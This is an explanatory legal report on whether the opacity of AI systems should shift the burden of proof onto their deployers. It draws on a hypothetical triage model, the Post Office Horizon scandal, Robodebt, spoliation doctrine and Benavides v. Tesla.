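# Should the Opacity of an AI System Shift the Burden of Proof onto Its Deployer?

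## Burdens of proof and the kinds of opacity

In a civil lawsuit, the burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact and which side loses if the proof falls short. It normally rests on the claimant, the person asking for compensation, who must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. This can be very hard when the claim involves an AI system, because many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot establish the reasons for a given output. Sometimes a company keeps the details secret, and sometimes even the engineers who built the system do not understand how it works internally. A person injured by an opaque system may therefore have a sound claim but be unable to prove it.

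Courts have already moved burdens onto defendants who destroyed evidence, failed to keep records or alone controlled the thing that caused an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses presumptions to help people injured by complex products, including software. People disagree about whether opacity is itself a good reason to move a burden onto the organisation that uses an AI system.

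### A patient sent home

Suppose a hospital buys a triage model, software that uses symptoms, vital signs and medical history to estimate how urgently a patient needs care. A woman comes to the emergency department with chest pain. The model rates her as low risk, and the nurse accepts the rating and sends her home. That night she has a heart attack that leaves her unable to work.

The company that built the model is its developer. The hospital is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. The British Columbia Law Institute, in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), draws much the same distinction but calls the deployer an "operator", meaning anyone with managerial authority over how the system runs. The Institute reasons that liability should go with control over the risk. The hospital in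 the example decides whether to use the model, which patients to use it on, what cut-off score to apply, and who checks the results, but it had no part in training the model.

Against the hospital, the patient would usually sue in negligence. She has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the hospital owed her reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it fell short of the care that a reasonable hospital would have taken.
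- **Damage:** she suffered harm.
- **Causation:** but for the breach, the harm would probably not have happened.

Duty and damage are easy to prove here. Such a claim is most likely to fail on causation, which involves several steps. Even if the hospital was careless in never testing the model on its own patients, the patient must still show that testing would have exposed the weakness, that the hospital would then have changed something, that the change would have kept her in the hospital, and that treatment would have prevented her injury. Canadian courts require proof of this causal link, though not with scientific precision, as the British Columbia Law Institute notes.

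She could bring a product liability claim against the developer, at least where the law treats software as a product. She would not have to show that the developer was careless, but she would have to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. One wrong rating does not establish a defect, since a triage model that makes occasional mistakes may still be safer than an unaided nurse.

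Here is what she will struggle to show:

- **Why the model rated her as low risk.** The developer holds the code and the trained model, and reading them may not reveal a reason.
- **Whether the model often underrates patients like her.** The developer has the test results, and the hospital has the records of what happened to other patients.
- **What the hospital knew.** Complaints, staff overrides and warnings from the developer sit in the hospital's own files.
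- **Whether more care would have changed the rating.** This requires a comparison with a model or a procedure that did not exist.
- **Whose contribution went wrong.** The fault could lie in the training data, the model, the hospital's record system that feeds it, or the way the nurse used it.

### What disclosure can cure

These gaps have different causes. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine-learning algorithms. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state hides how a system works. The second is lack of expertise, where the code is available but most people cannot read it. The third, inherent opacity, comes from the complexity of machine learning itself. A model that fits millions of numerical settings to data does not work in steps that match human reasoning, so it remains opaque even to experts with full access.

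Disclosure removes opacity caused by secrecy. If a court orders the hospital to hand over its test reports and override logs, the patient learns what the hospital knew. If the opacity comes from her lack of expertise, she also needs money for an expert who can interpret the material. Disclosure does not remove inherent opacity, because the developer can hand over every file it owns and the reason for the rating may still be missing. Ordinary pre-trial discovery is also limited because, as the British Columbia Law Institute points out, her lawyers can question a defendant's witness about facts but cannot make the witness give an opinion on why particular inputs led to a harmful output.

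Secrecy can also prevent the deployer from examining the system. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a supplier's statistical model, and when the teachers sued, the supplier withheld the source code and algorithms from both them and the district. After a subpoena, it gave the teachers' expert very limited access. A hospital that bought its triage model might be in the district's position, unable to produce the evidence even if it wanted to.

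Inherent opacity accounts for less of the patient's list than one might expect. It prevents anyone from finding out why the model rated her as it did, and it makes it harder to tell whether more care would have changed the rating. But the error rates and what the hospital knew are ordinary facts recorded in someone's files. A rule that shifted the burden of proof on every issue because the model is a black box would extend well beyond the issues that inherent opacity makes harder to prove.

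### Bathaee's argument

A stronger claim is that inherent opacity makes the legal tests themselves unworkable, whichever party has to satisfy them. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) set out this argument early and in full. American law relies heavily on what people intended and what they could foresee. Courts establish both from testimony, emails and assumptions about how people behave, but a model provides no such evidence. Bathaee distinguished weak black boxes, where experts can probe the model and roughly rank which inputs mattered, from strong black boxes, where nobody can do even that.

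The first difficulty is intent. A firm might set a trading program to maximise profit, and the program might manipulate the market because doing so is profitable. The firm wanted profit, which is lawful, and nothing in the program's design shows that anyone wanted manipulation. A law that punishes intentional manipulation then applies to nobody.

Bathaee made two points about causation. The first is that negligence law limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and if a model's creator cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. The second concerns tests that require a link between the wrong and the loss. Bathaee imagined an investment fund whose AI buys shares in a company that lied about a research project. To sue for fraud, the fund must show that it relied on the lie, but its model may have given that information no weight. If the model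 is a weak black box and the fund kept a copy of it from the day of the purchase, an expert could look for the answer in that copy, but would find none in a strong black box.

Not all of this carries over to the triage case. The patient is suing in negligence, so she does not need to prove intent. The foreseeability point also seems too strong for a hospital, which can foresee that a triage model will underrate some patients even if it cannot foresee this patient's rating. The British Columbia Law Institute takes that view and recommends that courts treat unpredictable behaviour as a known risk of using such systems. The patient still faces the problem of connecting a particular lapse by the hospital to a particular output. How hard that is depends on how much experts can learn from a real model, and Bathaee concedes that the strong and weak types are idealisations.

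Bathaee proposed a sliding scale instead of mandatory transparency or strict liability across the board. Mandatory transparency might amount to a ban on the most capable models, and he thought strict liability pointless where nobody can predict the harm and take precautions. Under his scale, when a human decides with a model's help, the usual tests apply, and blind reliance on a black box counts against the human. When the model acts alone, liability depends on negligence in deploying, testing and monitoring it. The triage nurse doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the nurse formally decides but in practice follows the score.

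### Two burdens, and who loses a tie

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, and proposals about AI often blur them. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a fact for the court or jury to consider it. A claimant who does not meet this burden loses before the jury deliberates. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

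The U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish the burden of persuasion from the burden of production in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). In claims for work-related illness and injury, the Department of Labor used a "true doubt" rule, under which the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had won black lung benefits under this rule. The Court held that the rule put the burden of persuasion on the party opposing the claim, contrary to a federal statute that places it on the party seeking the award, and Ondecko lost his award.

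The usual justification for placing the burden of proof on the claimant is that whoever alleges a fact should bear the consequences of failing to prove it, a rationale that *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* takes from the Michigan Supreme Court. There are exceptions, but the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 special education case, that decisions placing the whole burden of persuasion on the other side from the outset are extremely rare.

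Short of that, the law has a ladder of devices that help a claimant:

1. A **disclosure order** makes the defendant hand over evidence. It moves neither burden.
2. A **permissive inference** lets the court conclude one fact from another, without obliging it to.
3. A **rebuttable presumption** obliges the court to take one fact as true once the claimant has shown another, unless the other side disproves it. Legal systems differ on how much the other side must do. In a weak version it only has to produce contrary evidence; in a strong version it has to persuade the court.
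4. A **full reversal** puts the burden of persuasion on the defendant from the start, and the claimant need not show any triggering fact.
5. **Strict liability** takes fault off the list of things to prove.

The table applies the ladder to the patient's claim against the hospital, assuming that everything is settled except whether the hospital took reasonable care in adopting and checking the model. In the last column, both sides have called experts, and the court finds the evidence exactly even after weighing everything, including any inference it chose to draw.

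| Device | Hospital offers no evidence of care | Evidence of care is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient must succeed on her own evidence | Hospital wins |
| Disclosure order | The same, but she has the hospital's records | Hospital wins |
| Permissive inference | Court may find for the patient | Hospital wins |
| Presumption, production only | Patient wins | Hospital wins |
| Presumption, persuasion | Patient wins | Patient wins |
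| Full reversal | Patient wins | Patient wins |
| Strict liability | Patient wins, since care is irrelevant | Patient wins, since care is irrelevant |

The outcome of a tie in the evidence changes midway through the table, between two devices that are both called "presumption". Strict liability helps the patient less than its top ranking suggests, because the patient would still lose if the tie were about causation or, in a claim against the developer, about whether the model was defective.

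Inherent opacity tends to produce exact ties in the evidence. If neither side can say why the model rated the patient as low risk, neither has evidence on that point, and the burden of persuasion alone decides it against the party that bears it.

Judges have disagreed about whether a presumption of negligence shifts the burden of persuasion or only the burden of production. In *Chapman v. Harner* (Colorado Supreme Court, 2014), a man had died several hours after an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. His widow's expert testified that the procedure had punctured the aortic arch and that this does not ordinarily happen without negligence. She relied on res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that some accidents are themselves evidence that the defendant was negligent. The trial judge told the jury to weigh the resulting presumption with the other evidence, but refused to instruct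 them that the doctor had to prove he was not negligent. The jury found for the doctor. The court of appeals ordered a new trial because a 1958 precedent required that instruction and omitting it was not harmless error. The Supreme Court then overruled the precedent, holding that the presumption shifts only the burden of production.

Colorado's answer follows the federal model, which Congress chose from three positions recorded in the drafting notes to Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An advisory committee wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion, because the considerations of fairness, policy and probability behind a presumption are the same ones used to allocate burdens in the first place. A House committee thought that too strong and proposed treating the presumption as evidence. A Senate committee objected that this would confuse juries, and Congress adopted its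 version, which shifts only the burden of production. State rules vary. Indiana's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014) adds that a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence comes in.

The federal rule also applies only where no statute provides otherwise, so a legislature could write a stronger presumption for AI. Railway statutes are an old precedent. Mississippi made injury by a running train evidence of the railway's negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1910 because the railway had only to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made railways prove their own care, but the advisory committee doubted that the Court would still decide that case the same way.

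### Which burden, on what, when and onto whom

Any proposal to shift the burden of proof for AI has to answer an objection that Bathaee raised in a footnote, that the defendant would then face the same black box and the same impossible task as the plaintiff. Critics of an earlier draft from the British Columbia Law Institute raised much the same objection about companies that only use a model someone else built.

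The strength of the objection depends on the element at issue. If the hospital must explain why the model rated this patient as low risk, it will probably fail just as she did, and the shift becomes strict liability in effect. But if it must show that it tested the model, monitored its results and trained its nurses, it should have the records, because these are matters of its own conduct. The question "should the burden shift?" is therefore too loose to answer without specifying which burden would move (production or persuasion), on which element (breach, defect or causation), on what trigger, and onto whom.

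The British Columbia Law Institute's proposal covers most of this. It rejects reversing the burden merely because a case involves AI, which it calls "an extreme measure", and prefers a rebuttable inference of fault and causation at the end of the trial. The claimant must first prove that the system's output caused the harm. The court may then draw the inference if the evidence establishes neither reasonable care nor a consistent innocent explanation, and if the claimant cannot reasonably be expected to identify the specific lapse because of the nature of the system. It may not draw the inference against a defendant who took reasonable care, so the developer and the hospital are each judged on their own conduct.

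The proposal has a stronger effect than its name suggests. If the evidence of care is evenly balanced, the hospital has not established reasonable care, and the court may find for the patient. Under an ordinary permissive inference, she would lose. The proposal is not a full reversal of the burden, because she has to satisfy the trigger and the court is not required to find for her even then. But the hospital would be unwise to go to trial without proof of what it did.

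## Presuming that the computer was right

The British Columbia proposal would help people injured by an AI system. English law has a presumption that instead favours whoever relies on a computer's output. A court assumes that the computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. That presumption applied when the Post Office used figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to prosecute the people who ran its branches. In Australia, a welfare agency put a similar burden on benefit recipients through the Robodebt scheme.

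### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence only if the party relying on it showed that the computer worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), required the party to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement in the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

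In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. One of its reasons was that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by data entry mistakes, so proof that the computer was working adds little. The section was also fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills at Marks & Spencer were working, because a witness needed only to be familiar with how the tills worked.

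The Post Office wanted the repeal. It argued, the Law Gazette reports, that prosecutions for theft or false accounting might depend on its computerised records and could fail merely because those records did not meet the section's technical requirements. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the common-law presumption then applied instead.

On paper, the presumption is weak. According to the Ministry of Justice, once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. So the accused has a burden of production on one point, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a burden of production can decide a case if the other side holds all the evidence needed to meet it.

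### What a sub-postmaster had to show

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local Post Office branches. Fujitsu built and maintained Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in 1999. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the count came out lower, Horizon showed a shortfall, which could lead to a conviction as follows:

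1. The sub-postmaster had to pay the shortfall, or accept it as a debt, before the branch could move to the next period. Horizon had no option for disputing the figure.
2. Some who could not pay signed accounts stating that the cash was there. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if no money had ever gone missing.
3. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, used the Horizon figures as evidence of a loss. It did not have to prove that the system was reliable, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out.
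4. The defendant then had to point to some sign of a software fault. A branch could print only limited reports of its own transactions. Fujitsu held the full transaction data and its engineers' records of known errors.
5. To see those records, the defendant had to ask the Post Office, which could refuse on the ground that nobody had identified a fault that would justify the search.

The last two steps are circular, because defendants had to identify a fault before they could get the records they needed to find one. At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a computer expert, and her lawyers argued more than once that she could not have a fair trial without fuller disclosure. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

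Many others never went to trial. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. She later told Computer Weekly that "the prosecution should have to prove" that the computer was working, rather than the accused having to prove that it was not.

Defendants could also bear the burden of proof in civil claims. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton for a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007, the High Court treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not show this. The Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

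The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Solicitors Journal gives a figure of over 700 for 2000 to 2015, which is close to the usual figure for the Post Office's own prosecutions. The Crown Prosecution Service and other prosecutors brought the other cases.

It is hard to say how many of these convictions the presumption caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the blog Post Office Scandal, which has followed the affair closely, could cite no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it. The presumption could still have mattered, because it also affects what prosecutors bother to prove and whether defence lawyers advise a guilty plea. But section 69 might not have saved many people. After *Shephard*, a Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon, and Fujitsu employees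 did give evidence that it worked. The old rule would at least have made the Post Office address Horizon's reliability in every contested case.

### What the records showed

About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together in the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, and their expert eventually got access to Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its engineers' reports. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The next version was somewhat better but still had a significant number of bugs. These faults had repeatedly produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's transaction data without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

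In the criminal appeals that followed, *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of problems with Horizon and had consistently failed to investigate them or disclose them to defendants. By insisting that the system was reliable, the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and left defendants to prove that there was none, which they could not do without disclosure. The other three appellants lost because the court did not consider Horizon's reliability essential to the cases against them.

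The court criticised the Post Office's conduct, and the prosecution had always carried the legal burden of proving guilt. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. By October 2026, 87% of compensation claims had been settled and the redress figure was above £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). An investigation had also begun into the software that branches used before Horizon.

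### The attempt to change the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to software-generated evidence, including AI output, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The call for evidence closed that April. The Starmer government, which issued it, has since left office, and the ministry still says on its page only that it will publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

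Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026. She argued that a lone defendant cannot take on a large corporation, "let alone look in the black box". She withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a narrower one, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after the minister indicated to its supporters that she preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

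The main objection to reform is cost. Prosecutors use computer evidence in many cases, including routine driving offences. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish that a computer worked in every case that involves its output. That would count against restoring section 69 as it stood, but much less against the March amendment, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said that other countries manage with stricter rules. In the March debate (also on Parallel Parliament), he cited a letter from the minister stating that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and that France and India have their own requirements. He said that criminal justice there had not ground to a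 halt, but gave no figures on cost or delay.

A rule that depends on a reasonable challenge can also fail people who lack proper access to the system. In the same debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without that access. If a court expects the challenger to name a specific fault first, the challenger faces the same problem as the sub-postmasters.

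At its May meeting the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft is meant to promote compliance with two existing provisions on hearsay and computer evidence, which is a smaller change than abolishing the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October 2026, do not include even this change and leave the part on hearsay as it was. The presumption therefore remains in force after both the scandal and the review.

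American rule-makers have also delayed acting. Their proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) and planned to study a revised version further.

### Robodebt

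Australia pays many welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, holds income figures for the whole year. From 2015 the government's welfare agency used a computer system to compare its own records with the tax office's. When they did not match and the recipient did not supply better information, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

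Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half while on benefits. The system averages the annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and so calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. The system therefore raises a debt that the person does not owe, even though its arithmetic is correct.

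Before Robodebt, agency staff often asked employers for the actual pay records. The scheme passed that job to recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. If they could not find them, or if the letter went to an old address, the agency kept the averaged figure and could send debt collectors.

The law had not put this burden on recipients. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that the agency had to prove a debt and that averaging income did not prove one. The agency did not appeal his rulings, and few other recipients could learn of them because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that averaged income alone could not support her debt.

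By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging would need a change in the law, and that the Cabinet approved the scheme without being told this.

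### How far the lesson carries

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt was inherently opaque. An expert with access to Fujitsu's records could trace Horizon's faults, and the Robodebt calculation takes one line to explain. Horizon's victims suffered from secrecy and Robodebt's from an unlawful default, and both groups had to disprove a computer's output. These cases are good evidence for disclosure, but we can learn little directly from them about systems that nobody can explain.

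The Post Office and Australian cases also differ from that of the patient whom the hospital sent home. The Post Office and the Australian government were alleging a loss or a debt, so the ordinary rule already put the burden of proof on them, and enforcing it would have been enough. The patient is making the allegation herself, so she needs a departure from that rule. Horizon does support denying the hospital a presumption that its software worked. Reforming criminal procedure would not settle that for civil claims, and Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules as well.

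The presumption makes even less sense for a machine-learning model. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, and an honest witness could have certified that it was operating properly. A triage model that underrates a patient's urgency may also be running as built. PROBabLE Futures, an academic research group that responded to the ministry's call for evidence, argues that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for AI systems that output probabilities. The Law Commission's assumption about errors also fails, because a wrong score can look like a right one and can come from accurate data.

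An inherently opaque system would put an accused person in a worse position than Misra's. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud-detection model flags an honest claimant. There may be no bug to find, so even full disclosure might not help her show a malfunction. The agency may be unable to explain the flag either, but it can test how often such flags are wrong.

Even a good test result would not prove the case against her. Imagine 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 are committing fraud, and a model that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It classifies 99% of people correctly, yet 99 of the 199 people it flags are innocent. The agency would still need other evidence that this claimant had done something wrong.

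## Evidence destroyed, withheld or never recorded

The Post Office failed to disclose records that would have helped the sub-postmasters. When one side's conduct leaves the other without evidence, a court's response can range from making the responsible side pay the extra legal costs to deciding the case against it. The response depends partly on how blameworthy the conduct was. Courts are hardest on parties who destroy evidence on purpose, but they also help claimants whose opponents never made a record they had a duty to make. A hospital that cannot explain its triage model has not obviously destroyed evidence or failed to make a required record, so whether the same rules should apply to it depends on the reasons for those rules.

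### Destroyed evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was worth. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it, and gave the boy back the empty socket. The boy sued, but the goldsmith did not produce the stones, so nobody could value them. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the socket unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

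Lawyers often trace the adverse inference to this case. An adverse inference is a conclusion a court may draw that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. Pratt's direction was stronger, because he told the jurors what they had to presume. It was also narrow, because the boy had already proved that the shop took his stones and the presumption settled only their value. The usual justification is that a wrongdoer should not profit from uncertainty he created.

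The modern word for destroying, altering or failing to preserve relevant evidence is spoliation, and as Allman (2024) defines it, the word covers negligence as well as intent. American federal courts used to disagree about whether a careless loss could justify an adverse inference. At least four of the regional appeals courts had accepted that it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal Judicature. A revision of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) settled the question that year for electronic information. A court now works through these steps:

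1. It asks whether the party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit had begun or was reasonably foreseeable.
2. It asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps and lost the information as a result.
3. If further discovery can restore or replace the information, the court goes no further.
4. If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the prejudice. It might let the jury hear about the loss, for example.
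5. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour.

The drafters explained the last step in a note, which EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces. Someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably expects it to be damaging. Information lost through carelessness could have favoured either side, so an adverse inference might tip the trial in a way the information never would have. The drafters also thought that fear of severe sanctions had led companies to spend too much on preserving data.

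The intent requirement limited the sanctions in a suit against the retailer AutoZone. A U.S. District Court found that the company had spoliated evidence and that the loss had prejudiced the plaintiff, but because it found no intent to deprive the plaintiff of the evidence, it could order only the lesser measures.

Physical evidence falls outside the rule. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), which the Judicature article discusses, the plaintiff blamed a defect in a car but had not preserved the car for General Motors to examine. The appeals court accepted that dismissal could be justified even without bad faith, because the company could not defend itself. But nearly all of an AI system's records are electronic, so a patient suing in an American federal court would have to prove intent to get an adverse inference from almost anything the hospital lost.

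German courts are more willing to act on negligence. Under section 444 of the Code of Civil Procedure, if a party removes a document or makes it unusable in order to deprive the opponent of it, the court may accept the opponent's account of what the document contained. The Federal Court of Justice has developed a wider doctrine from this and similar provisions, called *Beweisvereitelung*, or frustration of proof. The doctrine applies when a party culpably makes it harder or impossible for the opponent to prove a fact.

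Negligence can be enough, but the party must be at fault both for losing the object and for depriving the opponent of it as evidence. A garage that throws away a broken part is at fault in this sense only if it should have realised that someone might need the part in a dispute. If the doctrine applies, the judge can make it easier for the opponent to prove their case, to varying degrees, up to reversing the burden of persuasion.

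The American and German rules have different justifications. An American court draws the inference because deliberate destruction is evidence of what the lost material contained. A German court can act even when the loss is no evidence of the contents, because it would be unfair to let a party benefit from a gap it culpably created. The German justification is more likely to extend to an opaque model.

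### Withheld evidence: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, which this report treats as the developer.

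After a crash, the car's computer compiles a package of data called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla, which can turn it into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla maintained that it had searched its servers and had never received the complete snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes of opening a copy of the data, he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then accepted that it had held the data all along.

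The plaintiffs asked for judgment in their favour, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the federal court in Miami refused both in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). To impose sanctions that severe, a court must find that a party disobeyed a court order wilfully or in bad faith, that this prejudiced the other side, and that no lesser sanction would be enough. A member of the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy, but the judge was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately tried to destroy or withhold evidence. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' fees and costs for obtaining and analysing the data.

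The judge also found no significant prejudice because, three months before trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for. Their success in recovering the snapshot therefore counted against a severe sanction. If they had failed, they could hardly have shown that Tesla had it. A claimant who could not afford a forensic expert might never learn that such evidence existed. Judges can be tougher when the evidence of bad faith is stronger. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that a judge in another case found Tesla's claim that it could not locate certain internal reports "not credible" and apparently a wilful misrepresentation.

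At the trial in the summer of 2025, the jury saw a video made from the snapshot. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path straight through the SUV. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Tesla argued that the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had failed to warn him and that Tesla should not have let it operate on that kind of road. A record of what the neural network had detected and planned was enough for both arguments, without an explanation of why it had planned that path.

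The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The dispute over the data may have cost Tesla much more than the fees it had to repay. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", and Tesla complained about it at length when asking for a new trial.

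Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups urged that court to throw out the verdict (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). Three states also intervened on Tesla's side. As a fallback, they proposed limiting punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

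Some rules are stricter about withheld evidence. A German court may accept a party's account of a document if the opponent defies an order to produce it. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.

### Records that nobody made

Courts sometimes help the claimant even when the defendant never made a record and so had nothing to destroy or hide. In the clearest examples, the defendant broke a duty.

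The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company employed about 1,200 people in Michigan. Before work officially began, they punched a time clock, walked to their benches, and put on aprons, greased their arms or switched on machines. The company rounded their clocked times to the quarter hour, which could leave out up to 56 minutes a day. When seven workers and their union sued for unpaid overtime, a court-appointed official recommended dismissing the claim, partly because the workers had no reliable evidence of how long these preparations took.

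The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). A federal statute required employers to keep records of hours worked, and the employer was in the best position to know the facts. The Court held that workers who prove that they did unpaid work need only enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much. The employer must then produce evidence of the exact amount or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. The Court reasoned that employers would otherwise benefit from failing to keep records. The rule applies even if the records are inadequate because the employer made an honest mistake about what counts as work.

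As in *Armory*, the rule helped prove the amount owed, not the wrong itself. The pottery workers lost their claim for time spent waiting before and after shifts because they had not proved that the company made them wait. Within that limit, the rule has lasted. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed pork-plant workers to replace the missing records with average times that an expert had calculated from a sample of their colleagues.

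*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* went further and shifted the burden of proof on causation. A father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool, and nobody saw how it happened. State law required the owners to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and they had done neither. The widow and daughter could prove this breach, but not that a lifeguard would have saved the father and son.

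Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, Tobriner (1970) held that the owners had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. An attentive lifeguard sees what happens as well as rescuing people, so the owners' breach had also removed the witness. The owners could not rely on the argument that a cheap sign would have satisfied the law, since they had not put one up.

Advocate Magazine's *The case of the missing evidence* describes this as a narrow exception for cases where the defendant's negligence makes causation practically impossible to prove. A California court applied similar reasoning in *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), which Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* discusses. A lawyer had let someone destroy the car that his client said was defective. When she sued him for malpractice, he argued that without the car she could not prove she would have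 won her original case. The court refused to let him benefit from the loss of evidence that his own negligence had caused.

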